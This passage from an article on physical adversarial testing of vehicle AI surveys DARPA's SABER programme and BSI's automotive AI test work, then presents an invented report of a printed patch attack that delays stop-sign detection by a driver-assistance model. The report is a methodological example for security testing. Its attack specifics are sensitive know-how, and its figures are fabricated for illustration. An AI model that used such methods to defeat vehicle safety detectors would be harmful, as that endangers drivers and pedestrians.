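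DARPA is addressing that problem with a 24-month programme called SABER, which will test military ground vehicles and aircraft in field exercises. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), most earlier demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers had full access to the model. SABER's testers will receive varying amounts of information about each system and must consider its different sensors together. In May 2026, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year contract for physical attacks and field tests under the programme. Civilian testers may never have full access to the methods it produces.

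Germany's information security agency, BSI, worked with the car supplier ZF on requirements and tests for AI in vehicles. BSI's *Automated driving as an AI application area* describes the results as a first step towards a technical guideline. The project produced 50 requirements, but the partners demonstrated the tests only in simulation, according to B2B Cyber Security. A follow-up project, AIMobilityAudit, was meant to produce concrete test criteria. The consultancy Advisori, in *Digital attack surfaces in the car*, reports that BSI now has a process for deriving such criteria but that large gaps in the standards remain. Advisori sells security services and is reporting second-hand, so its account is weak evidence of what the project achieved.

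Researchers have proposed protocols for parts of a test, such as the screen and cut-outs in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* and the ten-view naturalness test by Li and colleagues. Testers still have to write and report their own protocol for a complete test.

### A one-page test report

Shrestha and colleagues set a good example by describing exactly how narrow their physical test was. Their toy-car photographs covered only two models, indoors and on a driveway, from almost directly overhead, with the decals on a pickup's cargo bed instead of a cab roof. They also report that their hypothesis about the printer's colours failed.

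The report below describes an invented test of a driver-assistance system that shows stop signs to the driver. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react at 30 km/h and then brakes gently needs about 23 metres to stop, so the test counts any detection within 25 metres of the sign as too late.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | At 30 km/h in dry daylight, one printed pattern delays detection of a stop sign until the car is within 25 m, more often than a shuffled copy of the pattern does. Smallest gain of interest, set in advance: 20 points. |
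| Not claimed | Any effect on other detectors, at night, in rain, at higher speeds or on automatic braking. |
| Victim model | SignFinder 4.2, build 1187, confidence threshold 0.50. White-box attack. |
| Print | Three copies on matt vinyl from one inkjet printer. Two panels, each 45 by 12 cm, on a 75 cm sign. Median colour error 9 (CIEDE2000). |
| Camera | The product's own, at 20 frames per second, with a focal length of 2,000 pixels. Automatic exposure and white balance, high-dynamic-range mode on. Shutter 1/2000 to 1/250 s, logged for every frame. |
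| Conditions | Five closed sites on two days. Sign 3 m to the side of the car's path, with its centre 2.1 m high. Light at the sign 9,000 to 42,000 lux. |
| Controls | The clean sign, and panels of the same size with the pattern's cells shuffled. |
| Runs | 30 blocks (5 sites × 3 prints × 2 days). Each block has one pass per sign, in random order, for 90 passes in total. |
| Measure | A run is a miss if the detector never reports the sign in three consecutive frames between 50 and 25 m. |
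| Result | Misses: adversarial 18 of 30, shuffled 3 of 30, clean 1 of 30. Gain over the shuffled control: 50 points (95% interval 25 to 75). |
| Digital comparison | Pasted into the clean recordings: adversarial 27 of 30, shuffled 3 of 30. Gain: 80 points, so the digital-to-physical gap is 30 points. |
| System outcome | With the adversarial sign, the dashboard showed a stop sign in time in 12 runs, late in 12 and never in 6. With the shuffled control: 27, 3 and 0. With the clean sign: 29, 1 and 0. |
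| Failures | At site 3, the detector missed the adversarial sign in only 2 of 6 runs and the control in 1. One print lifted at a corner, and its runs still count. The team repeated two blocks, one because a lorry blocked the sign and one because the recording stopped. |
| Released files | All recordings, including the discarded ones, with distances, light readings, results for each run, scoring code and a checksum for the model. Researchers can request the pattern, which is not public because cars still use this system. The manufacturer has the full results. |

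The sample is the five sites rather than the individual runs, because runs at the same site aren't independent. The gains were 67, 67, 17, 50 and 50 points, with an average of 50 and a standard error of 9.1. With only five sites, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 25 to 75 points. The lower limit is above the 20 points set in advance, so the result supports the claim.
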